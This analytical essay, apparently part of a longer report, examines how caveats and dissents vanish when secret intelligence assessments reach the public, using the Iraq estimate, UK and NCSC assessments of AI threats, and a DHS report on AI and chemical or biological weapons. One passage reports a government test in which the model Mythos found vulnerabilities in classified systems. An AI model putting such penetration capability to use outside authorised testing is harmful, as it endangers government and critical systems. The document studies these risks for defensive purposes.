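In the secret version of the entry on making chemical weapons, the analysts were judging whether Iraq had restarted production at all. In the public version, the editors presented production as a fact and expressed doubt only about which agents Iraq was making. The secret estimate also includes the admission "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the weapons programmes. In the white paper, the editors attributed the missing information to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts", which makes a gap in the evidence look like evidence of guilt.

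The white paper acknowledged disagreement but didn't say who disagreed. The doubters on the tubes were the Energy Department, which had the government's best nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought the evidence for a full nuclear weapons programme "inadequate". The phrase "some believe" made them sound like a few contrarians. On drones, the dissenter was the agency with primary responsibility for analysing the technology. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* also notes that whole agencies dissented while the public heard only of "specialists".

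The phrase about the US homeland was an addition. Elsewhere in the secret estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq would probably attempt such attacks only if it feared that an assault on the regime was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. They had low confidence in their assessment of whether Saddam Hussein would attack the US homeland at all. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said neither CIA director George Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could explain who had inserted the words.

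The committee concluded that removing the caveats had "misrepresented" the agencies' judgements to the public, and that the white paper conveyed a level of threat to the US inconsistent with the classified text. The committee's vice-chairman, Jay Rockefeller, pointed out that the changes all went "toward a more dangerous scenario", a pattern that careless editing would be unlikely to produce.

The intelligence officer who wrote the white paper had a more innocent explanation for one of the changes. According to *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004), he told the committee that he had dropped "we judge" and "we assess" for reasons of style, because he didn't know whether the paper would appear in the name of the agencies or of the whole government. The committee answered that a 1998 white paper had expressed doubt without "we", in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".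 The white paper also drew on more than the estimate. The CIA had begun a public paper in May 2002 after a request at a White House meeting, months before senators asked for the estimate, and officials later merged that draft with declassified parts of the estimate.

Protecting sources can't explain these losses, because neither the words "we assess" nor the Energy Department's name reveals anything about an informer. The White House left both in when it released the key judgements nine months later.

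Better editing would not have corrected the public claims about chemical and biological weapons, because the secret estimate was wrong about them too. The agencies had judged with high confidence that Iraq possessed such weapons, but searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. On the tubes, though, the dissenters had the better case. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports the Senate committee's finding that the available intelligence pointed to conventional rockets. A member of the public who had read the whole estimate would still have believed in the chemical weapons, but would have had much better grounds for doubting the nuclear programme and the threat to American cities.

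Britain had a similar failure in the same weeks. In September 2002, its government published a dossier on Iraq claiming that some weapons could be ready within 45 minutes of an order. The dossier didn't explain that the intelligence was believed to refer to battlefield munitions, not to missiles that could reach other countries. Lord Butler's official review in 2004 found that the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about its evidence clear enough, and called this a serious weakness.

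The American rules on confidence date largely from this episode. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate was one of several that used confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004, after the estimate and the attacks of September 2001, Congress required evaluations of whether analysts properly express uncertainty, and the first version of the present standards followed in 2007. The standards apply to each product "in a manner appropriate to its purpose" and its customers, which gives whoever writes a two-page public summary considerable discretion in how to apply them.

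### Mythos and the classified systems

A secret finding can also reach the public through someone who heard it in a briefing, without any agency writing a shareable version. On 11 June 2026, Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, argued at a hearing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. He said that Mythos, an Anthropic model available only to vetted partners, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

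Twelve days later, an anonymous official gave a more modest account to the Associated Press (AP). The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this "does not mean" it was able to exploit them within that time. Using a vulnerability to break into a system undetected is a further step after finding it. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

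The two accounts don't quite contradict each other. Human testers may have exploited what the model found, or the model may have needed longer to do it, and a senator could fairly summarise either as breaking in. But nobody has published the facts that would settle it:

- where the testers started, since an attacker who already has an account on a network has a much easier job than one outside it;
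- how much of the work people and other software did;
- how many systems the testers tried, and how many they entered;
- whether defenders were watching and trying to stop them;
- how far the same testers would have got in the same hours without Mythos.

The last of these, the baseline, is in dispute. After the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, more than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected in a letter that described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of them used rival models for the same work, which gave them relevant experience but also an interest in keeping access to such tools. As far as anyone has reported, they had no access to the classified results, so their letter doesn't show that Warner was wrong, only that experts disagree about whether the model or the testers'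 circumstances explain the results.

*The Economist* quoted Warner accurately, but social media users then turned a test that the government had run on itself into an NSA breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, responded that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally. He thought the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted not having added caveats. He hadn't seen the results either, so his account of the conditions was a guess, though a sensible one.

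The NSA had little room to correct the record, because an accurate correction would have revealed which systems were weak, or at least how many, and that would have helped foreign intelligence services. So readers got the most alarming version from a named senator citing a named general, and the qualification from an anonymous official.

### Losses that readers can and can't see

Names and dates are usually harmless to cut. The Iraq white paper said that Iraq probably couldn't make a nuclear weapon without foreign material until "the last half of the decade", while the secret estimate said "2007 to 2009". Hardly any reader would have acted differently if they had known the exact years. In the Heron example, a bank can train its staff to recognise deceptive emails without knowing the gang's name.

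There are more exceptions in AI than in most subjects. The company that makes Quill needs the model's name so that it can search its records for the group's accounts. Dates matter when the tools change quickly, since a finding about criminals who used a model from two years ago is weak evidence of what they could do with a current one.

Leaving the baseline, the confidence level or the dissent out of a public summary can reverse a reader's decision. If criminals manage just as well without AI, a developer has little reason to restrict its model. If the assessors had low confidence, the developer should look for more evidence before it spends a year on safeguards. If the government's best technical experts disagreed with the main judgement, the developer should also test their explanation.

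Readers can see the harmless cuts. When a summary mentions only "criminals", they know it doesn't identify which ones. But they can't tell when a dissent has been removed, because the remaining sentence looks the same as one nobody objected to. Omitting the confidence level is nearly as bad. A careful reader may notice that it is missing but can't tell whether it was high or low.

The sentence "Criminals are highly likely to use generative AI in fraud" could come from any of these invented originals:

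- the paragraph about Heron, with two sources and a dissent;
- a police study that found messages written by chatbots on the devices of 46 out of 50 gangs, with high confidence and no dissent;
- an analyst's argument, without a single case, that criminals already use translation software and will surely adopt something better.

A developer should treat these as three different situations but cannot infer the original text from the public sentence. Waiting doesn't help, because when criminals do use generative AI in fraud, the prediction comes true whichever original it was based on, and the agency looks equally well informed in all three cases.

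Outsiders can occasionally tell that something is missing from a public summary. An alert reader of the Iraq white paper could infer from the phrase "most analysts" that some analysts disagreed, but not that the dissenters were the specialists. Only people with both versions could see how much had been left out. Democrats on the Senate committee had the secret estimate when the white paper came out, and they protested at once. Within days, Tenet sent the committee a letter that disclosed, among other things, the CIA's view that Saddam Hussein was unlikely to start a chemical or biological attack on the US unless American military action provoked him. As Priest observed, the distortions would have been much harder to detect if Congress had not insisted on a classified estimate, which Tenet had resisted producing.

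Even after the war, outsiders could compare the two versions only in part. The National Security Archive (2004), a private research group that requests government records, received a copy of the estimate from the CIA in June 2004, with text left on only 14 of its 93 pages. When the Senate committee published its report the next month, the section comparing the two versions was also heavily redacted.

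## The UK's intelligence-based assessments of AI threats

Nobody outside government has compared the British assessment of generative AI to 2025 with a secret original, if one exists, as the Senate committee did with the Iraq estimate. But the assessment can be compared with other public texts. The government published a much longer, footnoted paper on the risks of frontier AI on the same day in October 2023. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published a study that December, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its own assessment in January 2024. If one of these texts includes a detail that the short assessment lacks, officials could probably have published it there too. If none of them includes it, it is more likely that nobody had the evidence or that everyone thought the detail too dangerous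 to publish.

### Annex B

The UK government published *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* on 26 October 2023, a week before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The document was Annex B to a longer paper. The web version is dated April 2025 because it was updated then, but its judgements are from 2023. The original is six pages long including the cover, with fewer than 2,000 words, and consists of a summary, ten numbered paragraphs and a conclusion.

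The assessors looked only about 18 months ahead, because AI was changing fast and there was no agreed way to compare models, and they excluded military uses of generative AI. They discuss criminals, terrorists, activists and lone actors as attackers, but not hostile states. The military exclusion doesn't account for this omission, because spying and election interference aren't military activities. Readers would expect an assessment that draws on intelligence to cover foreign governments. Officials may have removed them for reasons of secrecy or diplomacy, or left them to other reports, but the reason isn't clear from the text.

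The UK government assessors described their sources in one sentence, which lists intelligence assessments alongside research, expert views and open sources. They did not give the proportions, include footnotes or name any experts. Intelligence assessments are finished judgements by other analysts, so Annex B is partly a summary of summaries, and any doubts or dissents in the originals could have been left out at either stage. Ministers gave the intelligence more prominence than the assessors did. It is the only source named in the subheading of the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the press release for the launch.

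### What the probability words cover

Annex B includes the British probability yardstick, and the assessors used six of its seven terms.

| Term | Range | Examples from Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less sophisticated attackers will manage attacks that were beyond them; the need for physical supplies will still hinder sophisticated physical attacks |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as everyone else; governments will lack full insight into companies' progress |
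| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks will rise; activists and lone actors will use generative AI for political ends |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
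| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

The UK ranges have gaps between them, presumably to keep neighbouring terms distinct. An American analyst who thinks an event has a 78% chance can call it "likely", because the US range runs to 80%, but a British analyst has to round up or down.

The probability yardstick helps only with the claims to which analysts apply it. The assessors listed six "most significant risks" for the period to 2025: cyber attacks, new digital vulnerabilities, erosion of trust in information, political influence, insecure use, and weapon instruction. They used a term from the yardstick only in the entry on cyber attacks, where they said they did not expect hacking to be fully automated. For the other five, they wrote "can", "could" and "may", which are not on the yardstick. "Almost certainly" appears ten times in the document, and three of those judgements are that unanticipated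 threats or risks will emerge, which is hard to dispute and doesn't help anyone prepare.

Where a yardstick word does appear, it may cover several claims at once. The assessors gave a single rating of "highly likely" to their prediction that AI would make eight kinds of crime, from scams and ransomware to voice cloning, more frequent and more sophisticated. If each had an 85% chance of growing and the eight were independent, the chance that all of them grew would be 0.85 to the eighth power, or about 27%, which is "unlikely" on the yardstick. They aren't independent, since the same tools drive them all, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 27% and 85%. A developer choosing between work on cloned voices and work on ransomware can't tell which of the eight the assessors were surest about.

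None of the judgements has a confidence rating, and the assessors cited no sources for individual claims, so readers cannot judge how good the evidence was.

### The passage on weapons

AI developers would most want more detail on the entry headed "weapon instruction". The assessors wrote that violent non-state groups can use generative AI to "assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They did not list nuclear weapons. They added that the safeguards of leading AI companies varied in effectiveness. Other barriers would persist, such as obtaining components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. But these barriers had been falling, and AI could make them fall faster.

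The UK assessment names an actor, a harm and a step towards that harm, which is about half of a threat model. The actor is "non-state violent actors", which could mean a lone extremist with school-level chemistry or an organised group with trained scientists and a laboratory. The harm is an attack with one of three kinds of weapon, on an unstated scale. The step is assembling knowledge, which might mean finding documents or working out why an experiment failed, and a developer would need a different test for each. The assessors gave no baseline, such as what the same group could learn from a library or a search engine. They also didn't estimate how much AI would help or how likely this particular misuse is.

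The nearest term from the probability yardstick is two pages earlier, in a paragraph on terrorism, where the assessors judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. Going by the probabilities alone, a reader would conclude that the assessors were more certain of this obstacle than of the threat.

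### What the open documents added

The longer paper of the same day, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, has more than 270 footnotes and names its eight expert reviewers, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The reviewers only commented on the text, which the government said represented neither their views nor official policy. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), written for the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), went further, combining the open literature with interviews of more than 50 experts in government, universities, industry and civil society. It is more than 80 pages long. All three documents discuss the risk that AI could help someone make a weapon.

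| Element | Annex B | Discussion paper | CETaS study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Non-state violent actors" | "Bad actors" | Low-skill actors |
| Harm | Chemical, biological or radiological attack | Biological or chemical weapons | Lethal biochemical materials |
| Step | Assembling knowledge | Acquiring materials; designing and troubleshooting experiments | Finding information that is public but hard to locate |
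| Baseline | None | Unknown, because studies had not compared models with web search | Partly implied, since the information is already public |
| Uplift | No size | Impact of current systems "still limited" | Limited for low-skill actors |
| Likelihood | None | None; experts disagree about the size of the risk | None |

The open documents were longer but added only a few sentences to the threat model. Help with troubleshooting experiments is a more specific worry than help with assembling knowledge, and a developer could design a test around it. Janjeva and colleagues doubted that beginners would get far, citing the "significant technical leap" from prompting a chatbot to synthesising a lethal substance. Neither they nor the government put a number on the uplift. Most of the additional pages cover bias, jobs, deepfakes, regulation, how language models work, and how intelligence agencies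 could use AI themselves.

The discussion paper, which draws on published sources, is much easier to check than Annex B. Its short passage on biological and chemical risks has 16 footnotes, so a sceptical reader can look up the studies and see whether they support the claims. Annex B gives readers no way to look up the basis for its claims.

The discussion paper said it was unclear whether frontier systems added anything to existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". The government published the paper on the same day as Annex B. This suggests that the assessors left out the baseline and the size of the uplift because they didn't have them, not because they were hiding them. The government had also only just announced its AI Safety Institute, which would test the most advanced models, so it probably had few results of its own.

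A secret study could have made the comparison. But the CETaS interviewees included people in government, and Janjeva and colleagues still recommended that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police commission research to build "a more rigorous evidence base" on terrorists' use of generative AI. Officials who already had good classified evidence could have let that recommendation pass, though it would have been odd.

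Annex B, the discussion paper and the CETaS study evidently draw on the same ideas, so their agreement on a conclusion should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence for it. The government used almost the same sentence in Annex B and the discussion paper to say that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. The CETaS study divides risks into digital, physical and political, as Annex B does, and uses the same label, "weapon instruction".

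### The NCSC's assessments of cyber attacks

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an intelligence assessment the NCSC published on 24 January 2024, was much more useful to developers than Annex B, published three months earlier. It divided attackers into three classes by skill and resources, divided an attack into stages, and graded how much AI would help each class at each stage over the following two years. The grades, from smallest to largest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift.

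| Stage of the attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers-for-hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Writing malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
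| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

This gives a developer the actor, the step and the rough size of the uplift. A developer could reasonably infer that a model's ability to write deceptive messages matters most for novices, and that in 2024 a model was unlikely to help novices much once they were inside a network. The phrase "from a low base" gives at least a rough idea of the baseline. The analysts also stated their assumption that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the period, and said that it needed regular review.

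The grades aren't tied to numbers, and the analysts didn't apply them consistently. In the table, the middle group gets "uplift" for deceiving people and for copying data out, but in the text the analysts wrote that most of that group would gain "moderate" uplift in both, which is one grade lower. The table grades the size of the uplift, but its entry for highly capable states writing malware is a probability. The analysts judged there was a realistic possibility, 40 to 50%, that such states had collections of malware large enough to train a model to produce code that evades security filters. Like Annex B, the assessment has no confidence ratings.

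Even so, the table shows that protecting sources need not prevent the kind of detail missing from Annex B, because a grade for a broad class of attackers at one stage of an attack doesn't expose an informer or an intercept. The danger of publishing such grades depends on the subject. Criminals gain very little from learning that chatbots write good emails, but a similar table for biological weapons would direct novices to the stage where AI helps most. That danger could explain why Annex B has no such grades for weapons, but not why it has none for fraud. The assessors may not have had the evidence, or may not have thought that grades belonged in a paper for a summit.

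The NCSC was more explicit than the Annex B assessors about secret material. It wrote that its analysts combine "classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open source". But this describes how the unit works in general, and almost the same words appear in its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, and its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November 2026 with projections to 2028. Readers therefore know that the analysts had access to classified intelligence, but not which judgements depended on it. Anyone could have worked out from public research that AI makes deceptive emails more convincing. Intelligence would help a great deal in judging the size of a foreign state's malware collection, and on that question the analysts put the odds slightly below even.

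When the minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 assessment at the NCSC's annual conference, he said, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment," according to Tech Monitor. The published text has no note of any removals, so the public can't tell whether it is the secret document itself or a sanitised version.

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment had no table of uplift and gave more space to predictions. In January 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to give only limited help in finding and exploiting software flaws, mostly to attackers who were already capable. It now judged that this would "highly likely" be the most significant way in which AI affected cyber attacks. It didn't explain the change, and developers would respond differently depending on the reason. If the analysts had seen real attackers finding flaws with AI, a company would want to search its own users' activity for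 similar behaviour. If they had relied on tests of newer models, it would want to run those tests itself.

One of the 2025 judgements is conditional. The analysts saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, "assuming a lag, or no change to cyber security mitigations". They didn't give the probability of a lag. If it were 70%, and "realistic possibility" meant 45%, the middle of its range, the chance of a lag followed by greater vulnerability would be about 32%. The total chance of greater vulnerability would be somewhat higher, because systems could become more vulnerable even if defences kept up. The analysts also thought a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack "unlikely" before 2027.

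The November 2026 assessment came out alongside the agency's annual review. In the review's section on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Secondary accounts don't always preserve these precise terms. The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* quoted the agency as saying it was "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK before 2028. In *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, the same forecast is only "likely". On the yardstick, that lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%, so a company relying on techUK's summary would underestimate the risk.

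In December 2026 the NCSC used stronger language, though in a blog post rather than a formal assessment. The post, by Peter Haigh, was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. "Major step change" isn't a term on the yardstick, so readers can only guess how far the analysts had moved from the cautious ranges of May 2025.

### The Five Eyes statement

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that the timeline "is not years, it is months". CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the agency heads cited no secret or classified sources or methods, and that their reasoning largely matched what public experts had been warning about for months.

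It isn't clear what would happen within months. In the previous sentence, the NSA and its partners predicted how capable frontier models would become, so they may have meant that more powerful models would arrive. CyberScoop took them to mean that hacking abilities then confined to restricted models would become broadly available to the public within the year. Later in the statement, the agencies used the phrase differently, writing that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

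These readings call for different preparations. If the concern is better frontier models, developers need to test their next model and control who can use it. If the concern is wide availability, restrictions at one company will only delay attackers until someone releases a comparable open model, and that delay helps mainly if defenders use it to repair their systems.

Public evidence supports the second reading. CyberScoop reported that open-source models trail the leading companies' models by about six to eight months, which would be enough to justify "months" without any intelligence. It also reported that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what an Amazon threat report had described Anthropic's Fable 5 doing. The Amazon report had persuaded the Trump administration to put export controls on Fable 5. If CyberScoop is right, some of the capability that worried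 officials was already available elsewhere, and the agencies' warning lacked the comparison between new and old models that would have shown how much was new.

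## The US Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats

The British assessors covered AI-assisted weapon making in a few sentences. Six months later, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished a 24-page report on that subject alone, which it published in two stages. The report mostly omits nuclear weapons, which a separate, classified Energy Department report covers.

### From the order to the published report

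In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons", and how AI could help to counter them. The secretary had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside organisations that test models, then report to the President on which types of AI model might pose a risk and recommend how to regulate or oversee them. The section didn't require the report to include probabilities or the secretary to publish a public version.

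The 180 days ended on Saturday 27 April 2024. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which trains and equips police forces and federal agencies to detect such weapons, delivered the report in late April, and the department released a fact sheet on Monday 29 April. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the fact sheet as "select portions" of the report, and Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, called it "selected excerpts". Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) instead announced "a new report", so its readers could easily have mistaken the fact sheet for the full report.

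For nearly eight weeks, the public had only the fact sheet. In a May interview in FedScoop's *DHS official*, Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran the office, said that the president's advisers had recommended making the report public. MeriTalk dates its release to Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) gives Monday 24 June. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also reports that the department discussed it on a Monday. Officials may have posted the file on the Friday and announced it after the weekend.

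The department published more than a fact sheet. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) called the June text "the full report", and MeriTalk treated it as the document the office had completed in April. Neither reported a longer original or a classified annex.

Press coverage left out some of the report's caution. According to Bloomberg Government, the office wrote that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks. Barr, reporting on the fact sheet, wrote that the technologies "will make it easier" to do so. Here a reporter dropped the hedge when summarising a public text, whereas in the Iraq white paper officials had removed the hedges themselves.

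### Nuclear weapons in a separate report

Although the report's title covers all four kinds of weapon, Callahan said her office had concentrated on chemical and biological ones. She explained in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that this was because AI had advanced further in those fields and some models had already taken in chemical and biological formulas. She added that the Energy Department, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was "doing a separate classified report".

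Callahan had been more explicit in the FedScoop interview. She said much of the biology and chemistry is on the open internet, where AI companies can collect it as training data, whereas nuclear research is often on closed networks and may be classified. Her office had therefore "ceded" the nuclear question to the Department of Energy. An Energy spokesperson told FedScoop in May that work on the report was "ongoing", and Callahan still described it as under way in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 1 July.

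This division follows the law fairly closely. Information on nuclear weapon design is Restricted Data, so a detailed account of how a model might help someone build a bomb would almost inevitably be secret. Chemistry and biology have no equivalent rule, and analysts can discuss at least some of their risks in public. RAND's *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological*, written in response to the same executive order, is on sale to the public.

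The division also means that readers can't judge the nuclear risk from how little the office wrote about it. GZERO asked Callahan whether her focus reflected how soon the country would face the threats rather than how severe they were. She replied that AI was more mature in chemistry and biology, and that all weapons of mass destruction were "low probability, but high impact". A developer worried about nuclear misuse would have to turn to the Energy Department. Its nuclear security agency later took charge of government testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*.

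Callahan was guarded even about the subjects her office did cover. When GZERO asked which threat concerned her most, she began, "I don't want to give away too many secrets." When FedScoop asked whether someone could use a chatbot to invent something harmful, she said, "We don't want to give people ideas." The second remark is plainly about an information hazard. She may have meant the same by the first, or that she had seen intelligence she couldn't discuss. The first remark may also have meant very little, since she went on to explain why chemistry and biology came first.

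### What the report offers a threat model

The published report covers more of the six elements than the British passage, but reporters found no figures in it for uplift or likelihood. Callahan supplied some of the missing information in interviews and talks.

| Element | The report, as the press described it | What Callahan added |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Malign actors", with no stated level of skill | Little beyond "bad guys" |
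| Harm | Chemical or biological attack; dangerous accidents in research | Chemical and biological threats are nearer than nuclear ones |
| Step | Learning how to make and deliver an agent; designing molecules; ordering work from remote laboratories | AI's help is "mostly on the computer" |
| Baseline | Laboratory access is still a hurdle | Much of the science is already online |
| Uplift | Lower barriers, by an unstated amount; some models often fail | None yet in creating a threat |
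| Likelihood | "May" and "could" | Low; the move from screen to laboratory is a three-to-five-year risk |

Nextgov reported that the office was concerned about "cloud labs", laboratories that customers control remotely. An attacker without a laboratory could use one to develop weapon components, possibly under a false identity. The British assessors had been almost certain that physical supply chains would continue to hinder sophisticated attacks, and a cloud lab is a way round part of that obstacle. Developers can test whether a model can turn a general request into instructions that such a laboratory would carry out, but the best safeguard is probably outside their control. The office recommended more oversight of access to remote laboratories. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that the office also mentioned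 "Know Your Customer" rules for high-risk services, which would require sellers to verify their buyers' identities.

The office also drew attackers' attention to cloud labs by naming them. It evidently thought that warning laboratories and regulators was worth doing anyway, which is reasonable if specialists were already discussing the idea.

The press accounts distinguish between types of AI model, as the executive order required. Large language models can help people find and understand information, while biological design tools help scientists work on molecules and proteins. According to Axios' *DHS*, the office noted that publicly available models could already improve scientists' ability to design molecules, but also that some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, gave made-up results and relied on data of doubtful validity. The office expected further development to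 make them more accurate. The phrase "malign actors" covers both beginners and trained chemists, but the two need different threat models because a beginner probably has more use for a language model and a chemist for a design tool.

Callahan's most useful statement for developers came a week after the report's release, when she said on the Washington AI Network podcast that her office had found AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". She wanted safeguards in place before that changed. Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America’s Worst Day*, an account of a talk she gave there, gives a narrower version, that AI was not advanced enough to help "the average person" build such weapons. A finding about average people would leave open whether a model helps a trained microbiologist.

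Callahan described the work behind the finding as conversations with the major developers of language models, foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics, followed by repeated discussions of the results with other agencies. She didn't mention a controlled trial or any other experiment. Consultation is a good way to learn what experts believe, but it can't measure uplift, and the developers had an interest in the answer. The finding also concerns the models of early 2024, so developers can't apply it to later ones.

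She also repeated a comparison people were making at the time, that ChatGPT was like "having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder", and that later models might be like a graduate student. The comparison gives a rough idea of the help available but not of the uplift, which depends on what the user already knows. Someone who left school at 16 would learn a lot from a biology undergraduate, while a scientist with ten years in a laboratory would learn almost nothing.

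Javed Ali, a former counterterrorism official on the National Security Council, told Barr it was unclear how far states or groups seeking such weapons would use AI, because they would still face technical and logistical hurdles in producing a working one. He expected AI to help more with research and theoretical design than with manufacture and use, especially for nuclear weapons. Callahan largely agreed. She told GZERO that physically creating these weapons "remains hard", and that she had become "more sanguine" while working on the report.

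### Two recommendations about secrecy

FedScoop's June story describes two proposals that would change who has access to what information. The office wanted "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN. It also proposed government-run training on CBRN threats, including particular high-risk materials and ways of spreading them, for model evaluators and red teams, who try to make a model produce something dangerous. Trainees would first have to pass a background check or get a security clearance.

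Agencies might need common guidance on classification because they could treat the same finding differently. For example, if a company told three agencies that its model could correct a mistake in a procedure for making a toxin, one might classify the finding, another might treat it as sensitive but share it with other companies, and the third might regard it as ordinary science. The company would then not know whether it could discuss its own result with the university that helped run the test.

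AI also makes the mosaic effect harder to manage. Callahan told FedScoop she was concerned about "newly visible information" that a model distils from scattered elements. Classification officers usually judge whether a person could combine the pieces, and a model may combine more of them. Biden's order had already applied this reasoning to the government's own data. It required guidelines for security reviews of federal data that could aid CBRN weapons or offensive cyber tools, and told agencies to consider that data sets that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Common guidance could make agencies more or less open. If each agency had to accept the strictest rule in use at any agency, developers would learn less than before.

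The proposed training would supply the harm and the step, two parts of a threat model that are particularly hazardous to publish. Accepting either a background check or a clearance suits material that is hazardous but reveals no intelligence sources. The training would also reduce differences in expertise between companies. The office reported "inconsistent access to relevant CBRN expertise", and Callahan said that some developers had hired chemists and biologists while others relied on their usual safety teams. Some had asked the government to examine their models, but the office preferred to give companies guidelines and benchmarks for doing their own testing.

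But benchmarks raise the same problem as publication. The office proposed standards for language models that would consist of questions, or lines of questioning, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found it unclear what this would involve. Attackers would learn what to ask from a public list of such questions, and the thresholds would show them which answers the government thought most useful. In the podcast, Callahan proposed that the government's experts work with the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, to put the guidance into an unclassified form that developers could use "without it being a specific recipe". She didn't explain how much detail the unclassified version would keep.

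Another recommendation was to include AI and CBRN topics in regular threat intelligence sharing. According to MeriTalk, the recipients were to be federal agencies and "state, local, tribal, and territorial" stakeholders and partners. AI companies might count as partners, but they were not named.

These proposals were not binding. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to put them into practice through existing federal groups. On 20 January 2025, seven months after the report was published, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

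### Seventeen unpublished assessments

The same order produced assessments that the public has mostly not seen. The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy, finance and food, and assigns each to one or more lead agencies. Biden's order told these agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days and every year after. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments by the January 2024 deadline, one for each sector and one for elections.

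In April 2024, alongside the CBRN fact sheet, DHS published general safety guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run infrastructure. The guidelines drew on an analysis of the assessments by CISA, the department's cyber security agency, but weren't a substitute for the assessments. They reported, for instance, that the sectors consistently saw AI as a means for adversaries to expand and enhance their existing cyber tactics, which doesn't tell a water company which of its systems are most exposed. Findings for at least one sector were partly made public. According to MeriTalk's *DoE Unveils Risks for AI Use in Energy Sectors*, the Energy Department published a summary of its own work on energy infrastructure.

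The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, read all 17 assessments. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO's December report, describes how it evaluated them. The auditors took six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk, checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, including at DHS, and judged whether each assessment addressed each activity fully, partially or not at all. They also interviewed officials and sent questionnaires to the councils that represent industry in each sector.

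| Activity | Fully | Partially | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluating the level of risk | 0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Identifying ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
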